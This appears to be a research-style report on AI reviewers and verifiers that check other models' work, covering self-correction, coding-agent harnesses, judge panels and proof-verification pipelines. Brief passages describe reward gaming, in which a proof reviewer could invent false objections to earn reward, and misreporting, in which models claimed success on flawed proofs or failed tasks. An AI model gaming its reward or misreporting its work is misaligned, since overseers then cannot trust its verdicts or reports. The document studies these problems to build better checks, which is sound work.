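A model that changes its answer may replace one error with another. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured how often this happens when a model reviews its own answer or when three copies debate for five rounds. They tested five models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. In all 14 combinations they analysed, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers ended up wrong.

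These rates don't measure the accuracy of a separate reviewer's findings. Nilayam and colleagues count any changed answer as a "detection", even if the change came from random variation. Their "miscorrection" rate also combines replacing one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one, which lowers it.

Accuracy can improve substantially despite a high miscorrection rate. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the researchers think majority voting among the copies may explain it.

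When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by two points. Nilayam and colleagues report that less than 2% of all changes were to right answers, but that is hard to reconcile with this drop. The model changed about 22 answers in 100, and about a third of the new answers were right, which added about seven right answers. For accuracy to fall by two points, it must have lost about nine right answers, or over 40% of the changes. Answers that the grading software couldn't read may explain some of that loss but probably not all of it, so the review probably damaged more right answers here than they report.

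### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

Unlike those experiments, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 17 ways to check coding agents let a second model test the work. They varied the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and determines when its work is finished. Seven models acted as authors on the benchmarks Terminal-Bench, whose tasks range from setting up a web server to rewriting old programs, and SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real problems reported in open-source projects.

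The separate reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less per token than six of the seven author models. The table shows the average change in the percentage of tasks solved. Costs include the author model's work, the review and any revision.

| Way of checking | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to test the work | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
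| Reminders during the work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Request to recheck before finishing | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13 to 1.20 for the best design |
| Bare rejection before finishing | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 |
| Separate reviewer | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

Adding a separate reviewer raised the share of tasks solved from 55.1% to as much as 64.6% on Terminal-Bench, and from 70.9% to as much as 77.5% on SWE-bench Verified. It increased the cost by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified.

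The researchers also built a set of 18 visual tasks, such as games and interactive 3D scenes. People compared the results with and without each kind of check, not knowing which was which. All four reviewer designs won more comparisons than they lost, by 13 to 24 percentage points. For the three self-checking designs tested, the difference between wins and losses was between −3 and +3 points.

Much of the visual result comes from one author, Qwen3.8-Max. With a reviewer, its work won by 71 to 92 points, depending on the design. The other six authors won by an average of about 4 to 13 points.

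### Rechecking and bare rejection

The bare rejection is a fixed message: an automated check has found the task incomplete, so keep working. The software sends it to every author that tries to finish, whether or not the work is right, thus acting like a reviewer that rejects everything without giving reasons.

Even so, its best gain on SWE-bench Verified was nearly the same as a real reviewer's (+6.2 points against +6.6). Much of the benefit of review on that benchmark may therefore come from making the author work longer. The reviewer's clearer advantage was that it cost less, because it sends work back only when it has an objection. It also led to more solved tasks on Terminal-Bench.

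A bare rejection makes author agents do much more than a polite request to look over their changes. After a rejection, they typically took 12 to 19 further steps and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. After a request from the software, they took only four to six steps. The best rejection and recheck designs also stepped in at 80% of the time limit if the author agent was still working, which left time for repairs.

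Extra checking can break working results. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a server that publishes a web page from each of two branches of a repository. When asked to recheck its work, it published test pages to both branches and left them there, so it failed a task that it had passed without the request.

A real reviewer can give the author a specific failing case. In the log-line task, the reviewer found one by trying a date that came before the internet address. Without a reviewer, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote 39 tests for that task, passed them all, and missed the fault. But in another run the same model found the fault after a rejection that gave no reason, so a fix was possible without the reviewer.

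In a second case, the fault was harder to guess. Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a program in Python from COBOL, an old business language. Its version handled ordinary valid and invalid transactions correctly. But when the reviewer tried a payment larger than the account balance, the Python program wrote a minus sign that the COBOL original leaves out, which made the file one byte too long. Qwen3.7-Max reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed. Without a reviewer, it reported success but failed.

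A reviewer can also find a real fault too late for it to be fixed. In a task about cancelling programs that run at the same time, the reviewer showed that GLM-5.2's code didn't finish cleaning up after a cancellation, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before GLM-5.2 had completed a repair. Zhang and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often each outcome occurs.

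### Showing the reviewer the author's log

The four reviewer designs differed in their inputs and instructions. Some reviewers received only the task and the author's changes, while others also received a full log of the author's reasoning and actions. Some had instructions to begin with the task's requirements, while others had instructions to look for claims and assumptions in the author's work and try to disprove them.

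| Material given to the reviewer | Starting point | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Author's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task and changes | Requirements | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task, changes and log | Author's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Task, changes and log | Requirements | +9.5 | +3.9 |

The log helped on Terminal-Bench, where an author may start services or change settings that don't appear in a list of file changes. On SWE-bench Verified, it made little difference when the reviewer started from the author's claims, but the gain from review was smaller with the log when the reviewer started from the requirements. On the visual tasks, reviewers did better without the log. Reading the log also made the review 29% to 43% more expensive.

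The researchers recommend giving the reviewer only the task and the changes by default. This is reasonable because it costs less, but the results don't show that seeing the author's reasoning makes a reviewer worse in general. The log may be worth the extra cost when the files show little of the work that was done.

### Small task sets and authors that got worse

Results differ widely between authors, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each author's average result across the four reviewer designs and the worst of the four results.

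| Author | Terminal-Bench, average | Terminal-Bench, worst | SWE-bench Verified, average | SWE-bench Verified, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +14.9 | +10.7 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +10.4 | +6.7 | +4.0 | +2.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | +4.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +9.2 | 0.0 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | +4.2 | −1.2 | +17.0 | +13.8 |
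| MiniMax-M2.5 | +7.9 | +5.4 | +9.2 | +6.9 |

With a separate reviewer, scores fell in 5 of the 56 combinations of author, benchmark and reviewer design (9%), compared with 27 of the 112 combinations (24%) in which the author rechecked its own work or received a bare rejection. A separate reviewer was therefore safer, though not safe for every author. Excluding Kimi-K2.7-Code reduces the average gains on SWE-bench Verified to between 2 and 5 points.

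Each benchmark contributed only about 30 tasks, and each author attempted each task three times. One extra success therefore raises an author's score by more than a point, so most of the drops in the table could be due to chance. The researchers chose tasks partly by how often models had solved them, to include some with room for improvement. The gains may be smaller on the full benchmarks, which could contain more tasks that authors always or never solve.

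The Terminal-Bench baseline may also have scored low by chance, since all 17 designs beat it on average, including those that barely changed what the author did. This wouldn't explain why the reviewer designs did better than most of the others, but it could somewhat inflate every gain on that benchmark.

### Three reviewers for one author

Tanveer's experiment tests the choice of reviewer more directly by having three reviewers judge the same 100 olympiad answers. The table groups the rejections by what happened next.

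| Outcome of the rejection | gpt-oss-20b | Same model as the author | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: wrong to right | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Damage: right to wrong | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Miscorrection: wrong to differently wrong | 12 | 23 | 0 |
| Critique ignored, answer still wrong | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Critique ignored, answer still right | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Total rejections | 28 | 59 | 2 |

Repairs minus damage gives the net gains: 12 − 0 = 12 right answers with gpt-oss-20b and 9 − 3 = 6 with self-review.

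The self-reviewer caught more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b (41 against 27), but its net gain in right answers was six lower because it damaged three right answers and led to three fewer repairs. Tanveer attributes this mainly to the self-reviewer's poor choice of which answers to reject. That explains the damage, but not why it led to fewer repairs despite catching more wrong answers.

A likely reason is that the self-reviewer could detect a wrong answer but was no better than the author at solving the problem. Of the 32 wrong answers that changed after self-review, 23 changed to another wrong answer, compared with 12 of 24 after review by gpt-oss-20b. In a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, the self-reviewer offered an unjustified formula that gives 42, but the correct answer is 38. The extra wrong answers that the self-reviewer caught may also have come from harder problems,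 which would lower its repair rate.

One hundred problems are too few to establish that gpt-oss-20b was the better reviewer overall. Its gain of 12 answers over no review is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005), but the six-answer difference between the two reviewers could easily be chance (p = 0.238). The evidence that gpt-oss-20b rejects fewer right answers is much stronger, since it rejected one and self-review rejected 18.

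Shortening the inputs may also have affected the results. Reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of long solutions, so they may have missed mistakes in the early steps or wrongly judged sound arguments to be incomplete. The cut was the same for all three reviewers, but it may not have affected them equally.

Because 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as approvals, the results probably miss some of the errors it caught and perhaps some repairs. The test also used only problems with numerical answers, one author model and one reviewer prompt. Another pairing of models could produce a different ranking.

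### Same model, same family or another family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared far more pairings in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, though in a simpler loop. Their reviewer only marks an answer as correct or incorrect. If the answer is marked incorrect, the author model starts again, without a critique, until the reviewer accepts an answer. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions covering mathematics, puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge.

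They measure what they call verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. With f the share of faulty answers, c the catch rate and r the false-rejection rate, and a the share of answers the reviewer accepts, this works out as

verifier gain = f·(1 − f)·(c − r) / a.

If an author gets 20% of answers wrong, and a reviewer catches 75% of faults and falsely rejects 10% of sound answers, the reviewer accepts 77% of the answers. The gain is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.65 / 0.77, or about 13.5 percentage points, so accuracy would rise from 80% to about 93.5% in the long run. The researchers checked the measure by repeating the attempts for 144 pairs of smaller models. It predicted the real gains better when the author had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

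The average gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked answers from other models in the same family (related models from one developer, such as Qwen3), and usually largest when it checked answers from another family. Models with strong reasoning training gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because their first answers already included a check. Two such families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, used phrases like "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their original answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

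Lu and colleagues found that reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Among pairs from different families, the gain from review fell as similarity rose. This supports choosing a reviewer that tends to solve problems differently from the author.

But part of the advantage of using a reviewer from another family comes from how the comparison is made. Verifier gain can't exceed the author's error rate, so a strong model can gain little from checking its own work. The cross-family average also includes that model's reviews of much weaker authors, which make more errors and probably more obvious ones. The similarity results have a related problem if strong models resemble one another and make subtler mistakes. A fairer test would compare equally able reviewers on the same author's work.

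Song used planted errors to compare ten ways of reviewing the same work. The comparison used F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| A GPT model, also given the original request | 32.3% |
| Same model as the author, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| Same model, in the same session | 27.1% |
| A lighter model from another developer, also given the original request | 24.0% |

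The three best results all came from a second model, but the difference between the GPT model and the fresh-session reviewer wasn't statistically significant. The two outside reviewers differed by more, 8.3 points, though the evidence for that gap is also weak. If the gap is real, choosing a capable reviewer matters more than just choosing an outside one. A fresh session alone added only 1.5 points.

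The harness experiment doesn't show a consistent benefit from mixing families either. With the Qwen reviewer, the two Qwen authors gained an average of 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with 5.7 for the other authors. On SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen authors gained an average of 2.6 points and the others 6.5. The study wasn't designed to test this, and the authors differ in many other ways.

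### A stronger reviewer or a stronger author?

If the reviewer is much more able than the author, a team could let it do the whole task instead. Review can even lose right answers that the stronger model would have reached alone, because it may defer to the weaker author's answer. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, reviewers wrote the final answer after seeing another model's attempt. Working alone, the reviewers had correctly answered 468 mathematics questions that the other model had not. They kept only 306 of those right answers after seeing the other model's attempt, compared with 467 after reviewing their own. On knowledge questions, they kept 218 of 493 such answers after seeing the other model's attempt and 449 after seeing their own.

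These losses came from seeing the other model's answer, not from reviewing itself. If you can afford to run the more able model on the whole task, it should probably produce the answer itself.

A cheaper reviewer makes more sense when it can test the work without having to do it. Qwen3.7-Plus could probably discover that one payment produced a longer file than the original did without being able to write the whole Python program. Zhang and colleagues also tried to limit deference by telling the reviewer in the prompt to work out the expected result from the task, rather than by the author's method, and to consider whether it might be repeating the author's mistake. They didn't test this instruction separately, so its effect is unknown.

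The type of task affects how much a reviewer without tools can contribute. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes far less work than filling it in, but checking an obscure fact requires the same knowledge as answering the question. For factual work, letting the reviewer look things up will probably help more than using a reviewer model from a different developer.

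Using the same model as author and reviewer can still be practical. An Anthropic developer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the author critical of its own work. A separate reviewer can also have its own prompt and tools, which can help it contribute evidence the author didn't have. If the available models are similar in ability and price, a reviewer from a different model family is a sensible choice because it may share fewer of the author's mistakes.

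### When a review is worth its cost

On Terminal-Bench, the best reviewer design solved 9.5 more tasks per 100 runs. Assuming its cost fell within the range reported for reviewer designs, each additional solved task cost 1.4 to 2.6 times as much as an ordinary run. The same calculation gives 10 to 13 times for the best bare-rejection design. On SWE-bench Verified, each additional solved task cost at most 0.6 times as much as an ordinary run for the best reviewer design and 8 to 9 times as much for the best bare-rejection design.

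Review added far more tokens relative to the original work in Tanveer's experiment. Review by gpt-oss-20b raised average use from 668 to 3,511 tokens per problem. Each extra right answer took about 23,700 tokens, 18 times what the author model had used per right answer on its own. Self-review was no more efficient, at about 25,600 tokens per extra right answer. A review can use several times as many tokens as writing a short answer, even if it would add little to the total for hours of agent work.

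The relative cost of review also depends on the author model's price. Qwen3.7-Plus costs $1.19 per million output tokens, compared with $5.37 for Qwen3.7-Max and $0.30 for DeepSeek V4-Flash. The average cost across the seven authors therefore understates the relative cost of reviewing a very cheap author such as DeepSeek V4-Flash, which also had the smallest average gains from review.

A fair test of a reviewer should compare it with other ways to spend the same money. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate arithmetic problems. Debate raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0% using nine responses per problem, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Kamoi and colleagues recommend comparing self-correction with strong alternatives that cost about the same. The harness study compares reviewers with other kinds of checks, but not with several independent attempts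 or a more expensive author model.

Review also becomes less valuable as the author improves, because the benefit in the expected-gain formula is proportional to the share of faulty outputs. At the catch and repair rates of gpt-oss-20b, review corrects about a quarter of wrong answers. That is 12 per 100 when the author gets 48 wrong, but only one per 100 when it gets four wrong, for nearly the same reviewing cost. The real benefit could be even smaller, since a better author's remaining mistakes are probably harder to find and there are more right answers that review could damage.

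The experience of Anthropic's developer fits this arithmetic. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the applications, the evaluator found significant problems throughout them. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer worth running on easier tasks but still helped with the most difficult parts.

A team that upgrades its author model should therefore reconsider where it uses a reviewer. It can stop reviewing routine work that the new model almost always gets right and where mistakes are easy to correct later, and keep the reviewer for harder tasks. Some easy tasks are still worth reviewing, such as a routine change to a payment system, where one missed fault could cost more than thousands of reviews.

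## Do repeated reviews, or a review of the review, make verdicts more reliable?

Repeated reviews catch more faults, but far fewer than they would if each review missed faults independently, because reviewers tend to miss the same ones. A second model that checks each finding mainly removes false alarms. Several recent systems combine the two.

### Requiring several clean reviews

Suppose a pipeline reviews each output n times and accepts it only if every review approves. If the reviews err independently, a fault is missed only when all n reviews miss it, so the catch rate rises from c for one review to 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. The false-rejection rate also rises, from r for one review to 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, because a single false alarm is enough to reject a sound output.

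The table applies this to a reviewer that catches 50% of faults and rejects 5% of sound work, when 20 in 100 outputs are faulty.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Faults among approved work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 50% | 5% | 11.6% |
| Five reviews, all must approve | 96.9% | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| Five reviews, majority decides | 50% | 0.1% | 11.1% |

A majority vote nearly eliminates false rejections but doesn't improve this reviewer's catch rate. It lowers the catch rate of a more lenient reviewer. If each review catches 25% of faults, a majority vote of five reviews catches only about 10%.

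Requiring five clean reviews is also expensive. Even if the pipeline stops at the first objection, it runs about 400 reviews for these 100 outputs, most of them on sound work.

By the same arithmetic, faulty work is more likely to pass if a team keeps requesting reviews and stops at the first approval. If an author keeps resubmitting faulty work and the reviewer catches it half the time, the chance of at least one approval in five rounds is 97%. A revision loop therefore needs a stricter rule than "continue until the reviewer approves".

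### Why the reviews aren't independent

How much repeated reviews help depends on whether the reviewer misses the same faults each time. If a reviewer with a 50% catch rate has an even chance of noticing each fault on every pass, repetition helps a great deal. If it always notices the same half of the faults, the fifth review finds nothing that the first one missed. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between.

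Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto on their feedback for student programs, rejecting any item that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid items, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. With 7.5% of the items invalid, about 5.5% of the approved feedback would still be wrong.

If the 14 judges had been independent, and each had caught 25% of invalid items and rejected 4% of valid ones, a majority vote would have caught about 4% of the invalid items. A four-vote veto would have caught about 48% and rejected only 0.2% of the valid items. These estimates are rough because the judges' rates differed, but the real majority did much better and the real veto did worse, which we would expect if the judges noticed the same obvious faults and missed the same subtle ones.

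The researchers also used labelled data to choose the threshold of four votes. When they estimated what share of each author's feedback was valid, a four-vote veto gave the smallest maximum error, 2.8 percentage points. A statistical correction for each judge's bias reduced that to 1.2 points, but it improves only the estimate of an author's overall quality and doesn't show which individual items are wrong.

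The veto was also less sensitive to missing votes. Under the majority rule, an item needed eight votes to count as valid, so missing votes counted against it. Repairing unreadable votes cut the majority rule's maximum error from 14.8 to 4.8 points but hardly affected the veto, which treats a missing vote as no objection. Treating missing votes this way is tolerable with 14 judges, but with one reviewer it means that an empty review counts as an approval.

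Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 sentence pairs came from a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

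n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Using different model families barely helped, and each of the three most similar pairs of judges combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

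Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people isn't always mistaken. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. A test of preferences between two answers gave a similar result. Kohli didn't test code review, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

An average can also hide the decisions that one more vote could change, as *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues about Kohli's measure. A ninth vote can decide a tie but can't overturn a result of eight to nothing. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the unanimous pairs and 63% of the others. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable signal for where to add reviews, although it can't reveal a fault that every reviewer missed.

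Repeating one model's review has the same weakness. Kong and colleagues ran their trained proof reviewer eight times and accepted a proof only if all eight passes approved. On 94 test proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the eight passes had been independent, they would have caught practically every invalid proof but accepted only 19% of the valid ones. The rule was worth using, but the repeated passes added less than one more independent review would have.

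Repeated votes don't remove every error. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025), GPT-5 judged 48 olympiad proofs written by a weaker model. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither taking a majority vote over five judgements nor including a correct solution in the prompt fixed the problem.

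### The Huang and Yang pipeline

The olympiad system that Huang and Yang built in 2025 accepts a proof only after five clean reviews. It works in six steps:

1. The author model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer and tell it to admit when a solution is incomplete.
2. The author model reviews and improves its own draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens in the first step, so the second step also gives it more room to work.
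3. The reviewer checks the solution line by line and writes a bug report, which separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.
4. In an optional step, a model goes through the bug report and deletes mistaken items.
5. The author revises the solution using the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the review five times. It gives up on one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

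Huang and Yang repeat the whole procedure, in parallel or in sequence, until it produces an accepted solution or they stop.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad with each of three models. The paper compares this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and choose the best one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena later ran the pipeline with Gemini on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

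These are large improvements, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's contribution. The pipeline also has different instructions for the author, a self-improvement step, repeated revision and an unspecified number of fresh attempts, whereas choosing the best of 32 finished solutions involves no revision. A fairer test would use the same computing budget and change only the reviewer or the number of clean reviews required.

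Huang and Yang didn't measure the reviewer separately, but Mahdavi and colleagues later tested the reviewer's prompt with other models. They used 204 proofs from 2025 competitions and took the majority of five judgements. They compared it with a prompt that comes from an earlier collection of graded proofs and allows small, easily fixed mistakes.

| Model and prompt | Share of accepted proofs that were sound | Share of sound proofs accepted |
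|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Huang and Yang's prompt | 94.1% | 45.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, comparison prompt | 46.3% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, Huang and Yang's prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, comparison prompt | 22.9% | almost 100% |

With the strict prompt, gpt-oss-120b's approvals were trustworthy, but it rejected more than half of the correct proofs. That suits a pipeline that can discard a good proof and write another, but it would work badly for a team whose engineers wait for each verdict.

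Allowing fresh attempts also gives faulty proofs more chances to pass. If the reviewer catches a faulty proof half the time and its reviews are independent, the proof has a 3% chance of passing five reviews in a row. If the author can't solve the problem and submits ten different faulty proofs, the chance that at least one passes all five reviews is 27%. That chance would be higher if the reviews shared blind spots. Any report of how strict an acceptance rule is should therefore include the number of attempts.

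### Checking whether the findings are real

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a mathematical model at the Chinese company DeepSeek and trained a second model to check its reviewer's findings. The reviewer reads a proof, lists the problems and gives a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had already scored the training proofs on the same scale. At first, the reviewer's reward for a correctly formatted review was

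R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the expert's score. This formula ignores the list of problems. If a proof deserved 0, the reviewer could invent a false objection, give the proof 0 and earn the full reward.

To close this loophole, experts graded a sample of the reviews themselves. They asked whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" on these grades, then changed the reviewer's reward to

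R = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the review follows the required format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with an invented objection can now earn nothing.

The meta-verifier's average quality score for the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96. It also supplied the training reward, so the increase partly shows that the reviewer learned to write reviews that the meta-verifier scores highly. An independent check by experts would be stronger evidence. Better explanations would matter to an author revising a proof, but the accuracy of the reviewer's own scores stayed the same.

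Shao and colleagues also trained the author model to review its own proofs honestly. When they asked it to write and assess a proof together, it tended to claim success even when the separate reviewer easily found flaws. They weighted the proof's score at 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the model accurately says it is worthless, but earns nothing if the model claims success.

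The meta-verifier then helped to label new proofs without experts:

1. The reviewer produces several independent reviews of each proof.
2. For every review that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes several assessments. The review counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. The software looks at the reviews that gave the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof receives that score.
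4. If no review contains a confirmed problem, the proof receives a 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose six of eight reviews approve a proof and two give it 0 for the same missing case. A majority vote would accept the proof. Under this procedure, the meta-verifier checks the two objections, and if it confirms both and two confirmed objections are required, the proof gets a 0. The procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no agreement rate.

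When any one of several reviews can veto the work, checking each objection before it counts can prevent many of the false alarms that repeated review adds. As an invented example, suppose the reviewer that catches 50% of faults and rejects 5% of sound work is followed by a filter that keeps 90% of the justified rejections and 20% of the unjustified ones. Each filtered review then catches 45% of faults and rejects 1% of sound work. Five independent filtered reviews would together catch 95% of faults and reject about 5% of sound work, compared with 97% and 23% without the filter. Shared errors would make the benefit smaller, but the filter would still reduce false alarms.

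A filter works because checking a stated objection is usually easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues rely on this, and the olympiad experiment by Nie and colleagues also suggested it. But a filter checks only the objections the reviewer reported, so it can't recover a missed fault.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 used far more reviews than Huang and Yang did. It started with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before any revision. It then rewrote the best proofs using reviews that had found problems, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. The system solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

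A reviewer that rejected 5% of sound proofs would pass a sound proof in all 64 reviews only 4% of the time, if its false alarms were independent. The proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 reviews, so the reviewer must have raised very few false alarms on them. Shao and colleagues report competition results only for the complete system, so the meta-verifier's contribution to those results is unknown.

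### Later uses of the idea

In 2026 Kong and colleagues tested the effect of rewarding explanations more directly. They trained one proof reviewer on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and explanations, using a model to compare each explanation with an expert's analysis. The reviewer trained on both caught 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the one trained on verdicts alone. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, but it suggests that rewarding sound reasons can also improve verdicts. Their checking model had an easier task than DeepSeek's because it was given the expert's analysis.

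*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, uses a closely related prompt. It instructs a model to check whether each reported defect exists and is analyzed accurately, and whether the score matches the defects. This check is used only to create training examples, not when the finished system solves a problem. A team can thus run the extra review during training instead of on every output.

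Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that at least one of several judgements of a flawed proof often identified the real mistake, so they had the model compare the judgements and pick the best one instead of counting votes. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of accepted proofs that were sound rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell from 99% to 91%. Averaging the scores of different models generally failed to beat the best single model at choosing between proofs.

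### More critics or more rounds

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of adding reviews for coding agents on Terminal-Bench. In the first, several critics review the same version of the work, and the author then revises it once using their combined findings. In the second, the system reviews the work again after each revision.

| Review | Tasks solved | Average reviewer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | 38,200 |
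| Two critics | 64.4% | 69,700 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | 79,500 |
| Four critics | 65.8% | not stated |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | not stated |

The first critic added 5.9 percentage points, and the next three together added 3.1. Including revisions, four critics cost 1.33 times as much as one. Four rounds cost about 1.6 times as much as one, because the author had to keep returning to the work. The results for four critics and four rounds differed by 0.3 points, or about two runs in 600, so the cheaper option, four critics, looks better.

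At two reviews, however, a second round did slightly better than a second critic, possibly because only a second round can catch a repair that failed or broke something else. Four rounds scored just half a point higher than two. A team that can run one more review could therefore use it on the revised work, though the advantage is small.

### When to use a test, a filter or a second reviewer

If a requirement can be checked by running a test, the test should come before the review. In Park and colleagues' system for simulating materials, the software automatically does a dry run of each simulation script an agent writes to check its syntax. All the scripts the agents submitted when the system was tested were syntactically correct, so the critics could look for errors the dry run can't detect, such as a missing option that changes the physical result without causing an error message.

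Two critics then vote on each script. A single "reject" vote sends the script back, but a milder "concern" vote does so only if both critics have concerns. Another model merges their feedback into one message.

Adding a committee with two critics raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95% on a heat-conduction task, and from 19% to 34% on a harder task, simulating copper deposition. The critics used GPT-5, while the agent writing the scripts used the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the gain may come from the stronger model rather than from having two critics.

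A filter is the better addition when the reviewer finds real faults but also raises many false alarms. Cloudflare's coordinator filters the findings of seven specialists. A filter also adds fairly little computation, because it runs only when the reviewer reports a fault. In the example at the start of this section, the reviewer rejects 14 of 100 outputs, so a filter would examine 14 cases, while a second reviewer would examine all 100. The team should save the findings that the filter removes, since a lenient filter can discard a real fault.

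A second reviewer makes sense when missed faults would have serious consequences and no available test would expose them. It should look for faults differently from the first, for example by using other evidence or checking another part of the requirements. For a change to a payment system, one reviewer could read the code while another tries refunds and duplicate payments in a test environment. If only one of them objects, the pipeline should investigate the objection rather than let the other's approval override it.

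If the author can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, and more model reviews of those steps add nothing. A reviewer is still useful for checking that the formal statement matches the original problem, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

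## How can a team test a reviewer before trusting it?

A team can test a reviewer by giving it work whose faults the team already knows, then counting how often it rejects, approves or returns no usable verdict. One workable procedure is:

1. Collect faulty outputs at each severity level, mixing real past mistakes with inserted ones, and about as many sound outputs.
2. Have people label every item before they see a review of it.
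3. Run the reviewer on each item at least twice, with the same prompt, tools and inputs it will have in use.
4. Record each result as a rejection, an approval or a missing verdict, and check whether the findings name the real fault.
5. Send the findings to the author and record what it changes, and whether the result is a repair, damage or a miscorrection.
6. Calculate the rates with their margins of error, and compare them with limits set before the test.
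7. Once the reviewer is in use, keep checking it, and repeat the test whenever the author or reviewer model changes.

### Building the test set

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, such as those in a bug tracker. Two experts working independently should reach the same verdict on each task. The guide also recommends balanced sets. If every item were faulty, a reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

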